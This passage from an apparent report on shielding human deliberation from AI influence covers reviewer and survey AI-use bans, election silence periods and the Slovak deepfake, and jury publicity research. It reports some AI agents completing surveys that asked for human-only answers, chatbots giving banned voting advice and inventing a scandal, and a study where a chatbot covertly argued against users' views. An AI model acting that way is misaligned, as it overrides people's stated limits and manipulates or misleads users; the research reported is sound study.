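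An earlier analysis, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), did find that AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient towards weaker papers. It covered more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences. The reviewers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between them may explain some of the leniency.

### NeurIPS supplies the AI and keeps a log

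NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, is testing AI assistance more directly. It randomly assigns volunteer reviewers one of three conditions for each paper: no AI, a chatbot with little guidance, or a chatbot with structured guidance. The chatbot is built into the reviewing website, and NeurIPS records all prompts and answers. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The experiment was still running when Kim and colleagues wrote in September 2026, and its web page gives no results.

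The log should show how people use the official chatbot, which surveys can't reliably establish. But it can't show whether a reviewer in the no-AI condition opened a different chatbot in another window.

In 2026, NeurIPS required that position papers, which argue for a point of view, be written mostly by humans, and authors had to attest that they had complied. NeurIPS (2026) ran all 969 submissions through Pangram, an AI-text detector, then rejected 178 (18.4%) and asked for proof of the authors' own work on another 123. In 22 of the rejected papers, the authors had either declared that they used no AI or left out the declaration.

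These rejections were based on a detector's scores, which are weaker evidence than two hidden phrases. The detector did pass one useful test, giving none of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, a score above half. Position papers are closer to value deliberation than most of what NeurIPS publishes, since their authors are supposed to argue for what they believe.

### Survey respondents who let AI answer for them

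Many researchers pay people on websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer surveys. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a short survey on both sites in July and August 2025, asking 250 Americans how they felt about drones collecting data on them. Software recorded when participants copied and pasted. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use if someone copied a question and pasted a longer text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI.

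In the basic version of the survey, 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk were suspected of using AI. The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect organised fraud, because 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses.

Xu and Malkin also asked 50 people on Prolific to promise not to use AI, explaining that they needed the real opinions of real people. They suspected none of this group of using it, compared with four of the 50 people who had made no promise. That is encouraging, but a difference of four people could easily be due to chance. Asking people afterwards whether they had used AI didn't help on Prolific, where all the suspected users said they hadn't.

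Making AI harder to use had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%. And 29% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

Other figures suggest that the problem is common. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from paid online workers, 44 had noticed AI use. This is a count of researchers, not workers, and it misses AI use that researchers didn't notice. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers used AI to fill in the 2026 survey, though nobody had asked them not to.

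### What this means for online consultations

A government or an AI company might use an online consultation, open to written answers from anyone, to find out what the public values. This would be cheaper than a panel and could include far more people, but the organisers would not know who had asked a chatbot what to say.

Xu and Malkin's results show how this could distort the findings. About 30% of the answers they considered human included a request for drone operators to delete the data, compared with 11% of the suspected AI answers. If a third of the answers to a consultation came from AI, the organisers would report that 23% of people wanted deletion. The suspected AI answers were also more alike, so they could look like a consensus.

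This comparison has a serious weakness, because 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk and nearly everyone else came from Prolific. Some of the difference may come from differences between the two platforms' workers rather than from AI use. People who answer a consultation also differ from paid workers in that they usually care about the result. This gives them less reason to rush, but they may use AI to make their case more persuasive or to submit it many times.

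An explicit request for human answers can stop some AI agents from completing a survey. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested agents that fill in web forms. Claude's agent completed 17 of 30 attempts at the basic survey, but none of 30 when the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent still completed 7 of 30 with that request, and Gemini's refused every version of the survey.

### What made people more or less likely to comply

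People seem more likely to follow a no-AI rule when they have asked for it. At ICML, the detector classed 59% of reviews as human-written when the reviewer had asked for the no-AI rule, and 47% when the reviewer had accepted either rule and been assigned the no-AI one. People who ask for such a rule probably use AI less anyway, so choosing it may not have changed their behaviour. But 62% of the reviewers who explained why they had not used AI mentioned following the policy, so the rule itself mattered to many of them.

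Heavy workloads and convenience can tempt people to use AI after promising not to. Submissions to ICML nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026, and reviewers who admitted using AI improperly often blamed the number of papers they had to read. About three-quarters of those who used AI said it saved them time. A panel that sends its members home with 300 pages to read by Monday would create the same temptation.

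A simple rule may also be easier to follow than a detailed one. Under the limited-AI rule, 36.5% of reviewers reported doing something it explicitly banned, compared with the 22.5% who broke the complete ban. The groups differed from the start, since everyone who wanted to use AI was under the limited-AI rule. Still, several reviewers said they had been unsure what was allowed, and a complete ban largely avoids that problem.

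Some reviewers broke the no-AI rule even though they risked being detected and losing a paper that had taken months to write. ICML can't tell how many others the threat deterred, because everyone under the rule faced the same penalty. Some reviewers thought the hidden phrases were already obsolete, since people and newer models could work around them. Like courts trying to catch jurors who break the rules, organisers will mostly catch people who are careless or who tell others what they did.

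Some organisers have stopped relying on a ban. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* lets reviewers at the machine learning conference use some AI if they disclose it and submit both the assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the AI. This gives honest reviewers a reason to form their own view before consulting a chatbot, but the conference still has to trust them when they say they wrote their assessment first.

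## Do campaign bans just before an election protect voters' judgment?

Campaign bans give voters a break from rallies and new posters, but they don't keep campaigning off people's phones. It is unclear whether the break helps anyone choose better. Unlike jury sequestration, which isolates a few people, a campaign ban tries to reduce the campaigning around millions of people who stay at home.

### What the bans cover

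The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, sees a ban on campaigning just before an election as a chance for voters "to absorb and digest all the information received during the election campaign" and then choose without pressure. Most of the Council's member states have such a ban, usually for about a day, according to the *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe*.

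OPORA, a Ukrainian group that monitors elections, counted 48 countries with some form of election silence and 159 without. The total depends on how election silence is defined. OPORA counts the UK among the 48 because of its restrictions on polling day, but the Venice Commission lists the UK among the countries with no silence period.

The table compares five countries. Slovenia's fines come from its *Elections and Referendum Campaign Act*, and the details for France, Indonesia and Ukraine come from OPORA's report on Ukraine's 2020 local elections.

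| Country | When campaigning must stop | Who or what the ban covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 24 hours before polling day begins, until polls close | Anyone who publicly tries to influence voters, paid or unpaid | €150–250 for an individual, €800–3,000 for a campaign organiser |
| France | The day before the vote and polling day | Material for or against a candidate | Up to €75,000 |
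| Indonesia | Three days before the vote | Candidates and their registered teams | Up to a year in prison and a fine of about $850 |
| Ukraine | Midnight on the Friday before the vote | Mass campaigning by candidates and parties | About $3–6 |
| Denmark | No silence period | At most, campaigning in the media or near polling stations on polling day | None for ordinary campaigning |

Moldova dropped its silence period for the first time in 2019. Slovenia has kept its ban but applies it fairly loosely. *Vodnik za organizatorje volilnih in referendumskih kampanj* (Ministrstvo za javno upravo, 2026), the public administration ministry's guide for campaigners, explains the rules. Under a Supreme Court test, a statement counts as campaigning if it is a public, planned attempt to win support for a candidate or party. A voter who mentions a favourite candidate to friends would probably not meet that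 test, but an influencer might, even if unpaid. Posters and posts that went up before the ban starts can stay, but it is illegal to add new ones or to drive around in a car covered with campaign material.

People who vote early often do so while campaigning is still allowed. Slovenia's ban doesn't apply during its three days of early voting, when 81,705 people voted in March 2026, according to ODIHR (2026), Europe's main election-observation body. In New Zealand's 2026 election, parties could campaign throughout almost two weeks of advance voting, except within 10 metres of a voting place. The ban covered the whole country only on election day, according to the New Zealand Electoral Commission's *Rules once voting starts* (2026).

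### Why the internet weakens them

Lawmakers designed silence periods for rallies, posters and broadcasts, which stop when the organisers stop. But according to one of the election standards collected by the Carter Center, every speech, video and message from the campaign remains available online on the last day, even if the parties do nothing.

Slovenia deals with this by separating what voters look for from what campaigners push at them. A news website can keep old election articles in its archive, but it can't show election adverts to someone who came to read about sport. Paid adverts on social media must also stop, even if the campaign bought them earlier, because the advertiser can easily set an end date.

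Enforcing the rule against everyone with a phone is harder. During Slovenia's March 2026 election, the interior ministry received 236 reports of breaches and passed on 47 for investigation, mostly about text messages and social media. Those figures leave out breaches that nobody reported. The rule is even harder to enforce against people abroad, and the Venice Commission notes that many breaches come from websites outside the country. Poland's ban applies only to media located in Poland.

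India has an extra difficulty because it votes in stages. Its silence period covers the 48 hours before polling ends in each area, so a party can hold a legal rally in a district that votes next week while television shows it live in a district that votes tomorrow. K.V. Prasad, a journalist writing for NDTV, argues that this is legal but violates the spirit of the law.

Some campaigners break the law as well. Before the Indian state of Jharkhand voted on 13 and 20 November 2024, the Election Commission reminded everyone that the silence covered social media. On 19 November the fact-checking site Alt News told Meta, which owns Facebook, about seven pages running election adverts. Some belonged to individual candidates from the BJP, India's governing party, and others promoted the party without carrying its name.

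Alt News reported in The Wire that some of the adverts then disappeared and five of the seven pages went offline, but it was unclear whether Meta or the pages' owners had removed them. Two of the seven pages were among the biggest spenders on Facebook adverts in that election. Alt News found the pages only one day before the vote, so the adverts had already reached people during the ban.

Ukraine's 2020 local elections had breaches on a much larger scale. OPORA found more than 14,000 political adverts on Facebook on the silent days of the various rounds. They cost almost $165,000 in total, or about $12 each, which is twice the maximum fine. Nobody had to pay the fine, because the electoral code didn't define political advertising on social media.

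The number of adverts was almost nine times as high as in the 2019 presidential election. In that election, Volodymyr Zelensky's campaign page posted 430 adverts on the day of the second round. Nobody had punished the candidates of 2019, so those of 2020 had little reason to hold back. OPORA took its figures from Facebook's public advert library, so they are reliable for paid adverts but leave out ordinary posts and private messages.

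### The fake recording in Slovakia

A campaign ban can also stop people from correcting a lie. On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake recording began to spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. Slovakia's 48-hour campaign ban had already begun.

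Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed how it spread that day:

- 12:05 p.m.: Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, shared the recording on the messaging app Telegram, where it got more than 13,000 views.
- About 3 p.m.: Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook. His posts got about 50,000 views.
- About 4 p.m.: the police warned the public about AI-made fakes.
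- Shortly before 10 p.m.: fact-checkers at the news agency AFP published an article explaining that the recording was fake. Facebook labelled it as false the same day.

AFP's fact-checker put the total at more than 100,000 views. That doesn't include people who received it in chain emails.

According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*, the ban prevented the media and the government from publishing specific statements about the recording. The police warning didn't say which recording was fake or whose voice it imitated. Some people still responded in detail. Šimečka called the recording "colossal, blatant stupidity", Tódová's editor wrote that it was a deepfake, and AFP's article identified both speakers. The ban seems to have made official rebuttals vaguer without stopping all rebuttals.

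Part of the delay was unrelated to the ban. No reliable tool for detecting AI-made audio existed, so AFP's fact-checker had to consult several experts, and checking the recording took about six hours.

The people spreading the recording ignored the ban, and so did Russia's foreign intelligence service, which announced the same day that the United States was manipulating the election in favour of Šimečka's party. Slovakia's foreign ministry protested and summoned the Russian ambassador, but it couldn't silence Russian officials. The ban therefore restrained the police and the newspapers more than it restrained the people they were trying to answer.

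French voters had a similar experience in 2017, when someone published a large archive of emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign a few hours before the silence period. Macron still won, but OPORA reports that neither his team nor the press could comment, which left voters to read about the emails on social media.

An AI-free panel could have this problem too if a false story about its subject reached members while they were cut off. Organisers should decide in advance who may correct such a story, as a judge can when something improper reaches a jury.

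### Did the recording change the result?

Šimečka's party lost to the party of Robert Fico, who wanted to end military aid to Ukraine. Some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake, partly because exit polls had put Šimečka ahead. But exit polls are taken from people who have already voted, so if the recording had changed many votes, the polls should have reflected that. Their error is therefore poor evidence that the recording swung the election.

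De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, suggest a simpler reason for the polling error, which is that many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and wouldn't talk to them. They also list other reasons for his victory, including old sympathies with Russia and weariness with the war in Ukraine. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Many people who heard the recording may already have believed something like it.

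The recording may still have had an effect. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that it could have persuaded some people to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home, but describes its own analysis as speculative. The available figures count views rather than votes, so the recording may have changed a few thousand votes or none.

### Does silence help people who decide late?

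A silence period can mainly help voters who are still undecided. Suppose 10% of voters decide in the last two days, and campaigning then would move one in 20 of them from party A to party B. That is 0.5% of all voters, and it would change the gap between the parties by one percentage point. An effect of that size could decide a close election, but researchers would struggle to distinguish it from ordinary polling error.

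Even if a ban prevented the shift, voters wouldn't necessarily have chosen better. Late deciders might use the quiet to think over what they had heard, as the Venice Commission hopes, although that would include weeks of campaigning before the ban. They might also be people who had ignored the campaign and only started looking for information just before the election, when the ban would stop parties from providing it.

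The breaches and court cases in this section don't settle which of these is more common. It is a difficult thing to study, because a ban usually covers everyone in a country at once and leaves no similar group for comparison:

- Researchers could compare Moldova's 2019 election with earlier ones, but the parties, candidates and issues had changed too.
- They could compare New Zealanders who voted early with those who waited for election day, but people who vote early have probably made up their minds sooner.
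- They could pay a random half of a group of volunteers to avoid political material for the last two days. They could then check how well each person's vote matched the policies that person had said they wanted. This would be the fairest test, though volunteers who agree to it may not be typical late deciders.

In March 2025, a candidate for mayor of Štefanovce, Slovakia, texted voters during the campaign ban, asking for their support and inviting them to a light snack. He won by one vote. In *SMS messages and social media messages addressed to voters*, the Supreme Administrative Court of the Slovak Republic says that he broke the ban but that it let the result stand. The judges thought the messages were too general to have influenced even one voter, and noted that they contained no sudden new information that his opponent had no chance to answer.

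That was the judges' view of the messages, and the loser might reasonably doubt that anyone can be so sure about one vote. But if the judges were right, banning such messages does little to protect voters' judgment. A ban is more useful against a late surprise that nobody has time to answer. The fake recording was such a surprise, and the ban didn't stop it.

### The free-speech objection

A silence period prohibits political speech just when voters are most likely to act on it. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not punish a newspaper editor for an election-day editorial that told readers how to vote. Alabama had argued that its law protected against last-minute accusations. The Court replied that the law made the problem worse, because anyone could make an accusation the day before the election and nobody could legally answer it on election day. Nearly the same thing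 happened in Slovakia in 2023.

International election standards are more tolerant of pre-election campaign bans. Those in the Carter Center's collection allow a silence period of reasonable length, and one describes such rules as reflecting "an overriding public interest".

European courts have objected mainly to long bans on publishing opinion polls. Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down an eight-day ban in 2007 and a six-day ban in 2013, and Slovenia's struck down a seven-day ban in 2011, according to I-CONnect's *50-day silence period on publication of opinion polls before election in Slovakia*. In December 2019, Slovakia's Constitutional Court stopped a 50-day ban from applying to the next election, which left the limit at 14 days (The Slovak Spectator's *50-day moratorium will not apply in the upcoming election* (2019)).

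These rulings don't imply that a one-day campaign ban is illegal. A poll gives voters information, while a campaign advert tries to persuade them, and a 50-day ban is much more restrictive than a one-day ban. Slovenia still bans polls and campaigning for the final day, and its Supreme Court has protected free speech by limiting what counts as campaigning.

### Chatbots that answer voters' questions

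Most silence rules date from before people could ask a chatbot whom to vote for. A chatbot's answer doesn't fit Slovenia's distinction very well, because it is new material, which the rules forbid, but the voter seeks it out, as they would an old article in an archive.

In March 2026, Brazil's electoral court (TSE) adopted a rule that does cover such answers. *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) bars AI providers from letting their systems rank or recommend candidates or give an opinion on how to vote, even when the user asks. The rule isn't limited to the last days of the campaign.

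A separate provision does work like a silence period. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish new AI-made material that uses the image or voice of a candidate or other public figure, even with a label. TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026) quotes the judge Dias Toffoli calling this "technological silence". Such a rule would have covered the Slovak recording, though Harabin and Marček had already ignored one ban.

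Companies were slow to comply with the rule on voting advice. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reports that in April, chatbots still answered users who asked which candidate was best. Organisers of an AI-free panel could ask AI companies to keep their chatbots off a subject, but they would have less power over the companies than Brazil's electoral court has.

The ban on voting advice also has a drawback, and Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters. Let's regulate accordingly* criticises it as too broad. Older online tools that match voters with parties mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, and chatbots could bring the same help to younger people who don't. Australia's electoral commission takes a milder approach by asking companies to have their chatbots send users to its website for information about the voting process (AEC's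 *AI & elections*).

One reason to worry about what chatbots tell people just before a vote is that the chatbots can change people's minds. Mila's *Regulating AI Persuasion* describes an experiment during Canada's 2025 election in which one in 11 people who talked to a chatbot set up to favour Mark Carney switched their stated vote to him.

Chatbots can also be wrong. The think tank Demos tested five AI products on a single day before Scotland's 2026 election, Local Government Lawyer reports. Their errors included the wrong election date, a candidate who didn't exist and an invented expenses scandal. Šimečka could deny the fake recording because he heard it, but a candidate whom a chatbot falsely accuses in a private conversation will probably never find out.

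## Why does isolation at the end leave earlier influence in place?

Isolation blocks only the influences that would have arrived after it began. Members still bring in what they have already read, heard or been told by a chatbot, and isolation can only give those influences time to wear off. A few days is usually too short for that. If everyone in the group has been influenced in the same way, even a few months may not be enough.

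### How much does a retreat remove?

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has moved a panel member's opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that half of the remaining change disappears every 30 days. After t days, 10 × 0.5^(t/30) points remain.

| Days of isolation | Points left of the original 10 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.3 |
| 30 | 5 |
| 90 | about 1.3 |

A three-day retreat removes only 7% of the change. Removing most of it takes about three months, and few people with jobs or children could spend that long in a hotel. Participants could avoid AI at home instead, but organisers would have to rely on the kind of promise that many ICML reviewers broke.

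The calculation assumes that opinions drift back on their own. They often do, because people return to their older convictions and their friends challenge the new opinion. But if AI has moved the friends in the same direction, they will confirm the new opinion instead. Members of an isolated panel can confirm each other's new opinions in the same way.

Group voting can also magnify a small shift in members' initial views. In *The American Jury*, a 1960s study, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel used interviews with jurors from 225 trials to work out how each jury had first voted. The side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reports that later studies found the same pattern. Suppose each of 12 jurors independently has a 45% chance of favouring conviction at the start. The chance that at least seven do is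 26%. If news coverage raises each juror's chance to 55%, the chance of a majority for conviction rises to 53%.

Time also does little to undo chatbots' influence on which options people think of. If chatbots usually describe a difficult request as a choice between answering and refusing, a panel that has absorbed this framing might debate the two for a week without considering a third option, such as putting the user in touch with a person. The framing hasn't shifted any member's opinion, so there is no shift to fade. People can also carry over a chatbot's words, as the players who picked up "mug" did, though that experiment tested them only minutes later.

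### Does pretrial publicity survive the trial?

Trials offer the best test of these ideas, because researchers have spent decades studying the preconceptions jurors bring into court. In a typical experiment, some mock jurors read damaging news about a defendant and others read something neutral. Everyone then reads or watches the same trial and gives a verdict.

*The Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Juror Verdicts* (Steblay, Besirevic and colleagues, 1999) combined 44 such tests, which had 5,755 participants in total. The average correlation between seeing negative publicity and judging the defendant guilty was 0.16, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one. If half of the mock jurors convicted, this correlation would mean that about 58% of those who had seen the publicity convicted, compared with 42% of the others.

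*Personal Beliefs and Public Print* (Locatelli, 2011), a later analysis of 99 studies, separates opinions before the trial from opinions after it. The average correlation was 0.32 across 37 estimates from before the trial and 0.16 across 68 estimates from after it. The trial evidence therefore seems to remove about half of the effect, although the two averages come from partly different studies.

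Locatelli calculated that the true effect of pretrial publicity after a trial could be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.55, depending on how a study was designed. The effect was largest when the evidence was moderately strong, which leaves jurors most room to rely on something other than the evidence. It was smaller when the mock trial was more realistic, so it may be smaller still in court. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a master's thesis that analysed 98 effects, found that publicity works in both directions, with coverage that favours the defendant making people less likely to think the defendant guilty.

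Studies of real trials disagree. Jon Bruschke, a communications researcher, considers the effect of publicity massively overstated, according to Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury’s Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*. He and a colleague compared federal murder trials and found similar conviction rates in heavily publicised and unpublicised cases. But they counted articles without recording whether the articles were hostile to the defendant. In a study of Indiana courts described by Locatelli, judges reported whether a case had received significant publicity, and publicity was linked to verdicts only when the evidence was moderately strong. Neither study assigned publicity at random, and famous defendants may get better lawyers.

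### The Sean Bell shadow jury

For *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?* (2014), Daftary-Kapur and Penrod had mock jurors follow the trial of New York police officers over the fatal shooting of Sean Bell as it happened. Over ten weeks, 115 New Yorkers and 156 people in Boston read the testimony online in six sessions. The New Yorkers had seen ordinary news coverage since the shooting, about 14 months earlier. The Bostonians read articles selected by the researchers two weeks before the trial began.

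Among New Yorkers whose exposure had favoured the prosecution, 72.4% found the officers guilty on at least one count, compared with 40.6% of those whose exposure had favoured the defence. In Boston the figures were 62.8% and 40%. The gap appeared by the opening statements and lasted through the evidence, the closing statements and the judge's instructions.

The Boston result is stronger evidence that publicity caused the difference, because the researchers decided what people read. New Yorkers chose their own news, and someone who already distrusted the police may have chosen news that fit that view. They could also have seen new coverage during the 14 months, so the study doesn't prove that an article from the first week was still affecting them. It does show that they were still not neutral after 14 months of ordinary life.

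### Can jurors talk each other out of it?

Deliberation made no significant difference to the effect of publicity in Locatelli's analysis, though courts often hope it will correct individual bias. Single experiments have found that deliberation reduced the effect, increased it or left it unchanged.

Some of this variation may depend on who is deliberating. *What Drives a Jury’s Deliberation?* (2022) examined the discussions of 63 mock juries. Their discussion of the evidence favoured the prosecution when all the members had read negative coverage of the defendant, and the defence when all had read negative coverage of the victim.

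Juries whose members had different exposure to publicity are less predictable. The psychologists Christine Ruva and Anthony Coy compared 96 mock juries and found that deliberation can strengthen a bias that members share and can also pass it to jurors who never saw the publicity, according to Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*. In an earlier experiment with 648 mock jurors, also summarised by Palo Alto University, mixing people with different exposure could make their decisions less biased. Both results can hold, because exposed jurors may become less biased while unexposed ones become more so. Deliberation could therefore either spread or reduce AI's influence on a panel that includes both heavy users and non-users.

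A juror who no longer remembers where a fact came from can't decide to ignore it, however honest the juror is. In Ruva and McEvoy's *Negative and Positive Pretrial Publicity Affect Juror Memory and Decision Making*, people read news articles five days before watching a murder trial, and the articles still affected their verdicts. The participants also had to say whether facts came from the trial or from the news. In a related experiment that Locatelli describes, jurors who had deliberated were more likely to mistake publicity for evidence. Someone who has asked a chatbot thousands of questions would have the same difficulty remembering which facts came from it.

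### Why telling people to ignore it often fails

In the Bell study, the usual instructions to decide only on the evidence had no visible effect, and stronger wording can backfire. In Locatelli's experiment, participants read a news article and then the transcript of an assault trial. Among those who had read that the defendant confessed, a stern instruction to disregard publicity produced more guilty verdicts. People may resent being told what to think, or trying to suppress a thought may make them think about it more.

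A good reason can help people disregard what they have heard. In an experiment by the psychologists Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors heard a recorded confession that the judge then excluded. When the judge said the police had obtained it illegally, jurors tended to use it anyway. When the judge said it was barely audible, they decided much as if they had never heard it. People seem willing to discard information they consider unreliable, but reluctant to discard information they believe just because a procedural rule requires it.

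This is discouraging for AI-free deliberation, because members told to set aside what they learned from AI would mostly believe it, and much of it would be true.

### The courts' earlier remedies

American courts also try to deal with publicity before the trial starts. They settled the basic standard in 1807, when former vice-president Aaron Burr, on trial for treason, argued that newspaper stories had made an impartial jury impossible. The court held that knowing about a case does not disqualify a juror. The defence has to show that the juror is actually biased and can't decide on the evidence.

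Judges therefore question potential jurors. Often they ask the whole group whether anyone has heard about the case, which gives people little reason to think hard or admit much. Asking each person separately takes longer but reveals more. *Twitter Taint*, a law review comment, argues that defendants should have a right to individual questioning when coverage is nationwide and highly prejudicial. But even individual questioning depends on jurors knowing how the news has affected them. *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* reports that many jurors think they can ignore the news and many judges think they can correct for it, but both are typically wrong.

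Moving the trial, or bringing in jurors from elsewhere, avoids this problem. In the Bell study, 85% of the New Yorkers already knew of the case but only 5% of the Bostonians did, so few jurors in Boston would have heard of it before the trial. But moving a trial is expensive, and judges worry about how the local community will react. After a court moved the trial of the police officers who beat Rodney King, a jury in a mostly white community acquitted them and riots followed. Courts rarely move even death-penalty cases, although media coverage of them is often highly negative and sensational, according to Palo Alto University's *Extra! Extra! Read all about it*.

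When police are tried for a shooting, a court can use jurors from another city, who can judge as well as locals whether the police fired without good reason. Organisers of an AI-free panel have no equivalent option. They could recruit in a country where few people use chatbots, but people there would also have different values, so the panel would not represent the public it was meant to speak for.

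Delaying a trial is the remedy that relies on earlier influence fading. In an experiment with deliberating juries by Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990), which Locatelli describes, a delay weakened the effect of factual publicity, such as a defendant's previous convictions, but not the effect of emotional publicity about a hit-and-run. Steblay and colleagues found larger effects in studies with a longer gap between the publicity and the verdict, the opposite of what we would expect if influence simply faded, although few experiments can wait for months. Real news coverage can also start again when the trial begins. Exposure to AI doesn't stop, so postponing a panel by a year would give its members another year of using chatbots.

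As a last resort, an appeal court can overturn the verdict. The US Supreme Court did this in a few extreme cases in the 1960s. It could because a new jury can hear the same evidence. If organisers decided that AI had influenced a panel too much, they would have to recruit the next one from the same public.

### What cardinals hear before the doors close

Cardinals meet for about two weeks before a conclave. In 2025 they first met the day after Pope Francis died, and they held 12 meetings before entering the Sistine Chapel. Cardinals too old to vote can attend and speak. The rules forbid electors to promise their votes but allow them to exchange views about the election, which they do over dinner as well as at the meetings.

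These meetings can matter a great deal. In 2013 Jorge Bergoglio gave a short speech at one about a Church that should go out to people on the margins. Cardinals who heard it later said it had impressed them, and he was elected a few days afterwards. The article about Cardinal Parolin and the video of Cardinal Tagle also reached the electors at this stage. The Vatican wants the cardinals to hear each other before they vote, so it could not simply start the isolation earlier.

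An even earlier influence is the choice of electors. Popes appoint the cardinals, and Francis had appointed about four-fifths of those who voted in 2025, more than the two-thirds needed to win. These appointments affect which opinions are in the room, and locked doors and signal jammers can't change that. They do not settle the result, however. John Paul II or Benedict XVI had appointed every elector in 2013, yet the electors chose Francis, who took the Church in a noticeably different direction. An AI company that picks the members of its own values panel has the same kind of influence before the panel is isolated.

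### How long do chatbots' effects last?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up so far. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or human persuader, then rated it again. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional fundraisers. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

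The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 people rated the policies again. Two other experiments measured persistence over shorter periods:

- *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also tested British adults on political issues. Conversations with the model GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a written message did.
- Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, included a side test with about 2,900 Americans. They discussed social media with a chatbot that was set up either to praise it or to give a balanced view. The shift is measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary.

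| Experiment | Shift straight afterwards | What remained later |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 after three weeks (60%) |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4o | About 10 points, judging from the comparison with the written message | 36–42% after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months (14%) |
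| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |

The first two results are close to the 30-day half-life in the illustration, but the third is not. With that half-life, 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.01 in ten months, but 1.9 remained, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. Most of the change seems to fade within weeks, while a small part lasts much longer. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and questions, but it suggests that a second month of isolation would remove less of the change than the first.

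Changes in factual beliefs can last longer. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found a reduction of about 20% that had not shrunk after two months. This influence was probably good, but a false belief might also last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and that people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

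### Ordinary chatbot use may change people much less

In most of these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people and paid those people to discuss a chosen topic. The main experiment by Velez and colleagues was closer to everyday life. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. Over the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' opinions of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

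The secret campaign hardly worked, moving opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, some people who had been using the ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The single conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

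The main obstacle was the lack of opportunities to mention basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the people targeted by the secret campaign never saw basic income mentioned. If the campaign had no effect on those people, its effect on the rest was still only about 0.057.

This is the best reason to doubt that AI has already changed people's values much, but it is less reassuring about values than about policies. Few people talk to a chatbot about basic income, whereas in almost every conversation an assistant gives an example of how tactful, cautious or blunt to be. Eight weeks is also short compared with years of use. The experiment pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so it could not test what happens when everyone's views shift in the same direction and they then talk to each other.

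### Blocking late influence is still worthwhile

If influence fades, the most recent influence is the strongest. The AI conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied had almost seven times as much effect immediately afterwards as they had months later. Keeping a panel member away from a chatbot on the evening before the vote therefore prevents much more influence than keeping the same member away the previous spring. Silence periods before elections rest partly on the same idea.

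A panel also creates the opportunity that was missing in the basic income experiment. Once members know they must decide how chatbots should talk about euthanasia, they have a strong reason to ask one about it at length. An ordinary chatbot hasn't been instructed to persuade them, so 0.36 is probably too high an estimate of the effect. But the conversation would be about the subject they are deciding, and it would come at the worst time, shortly before they decide. Other members would also have little time to respond to its influence.

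### There is no untouched baseline to compare with

To find out how much AI had changed a panel's values, organisers would need to know what those values would have been without it, and nobody knows that. Studying people who don't use chatbots can't settle it, because they differ from users in other ways and still encounter AI indirectly. The control group in the basic income experiment also used a chatbot for 12 weeks, so the experiment measured the effect of adding secret persuasion to a chatbot rather than the effect of having chatbots at all.

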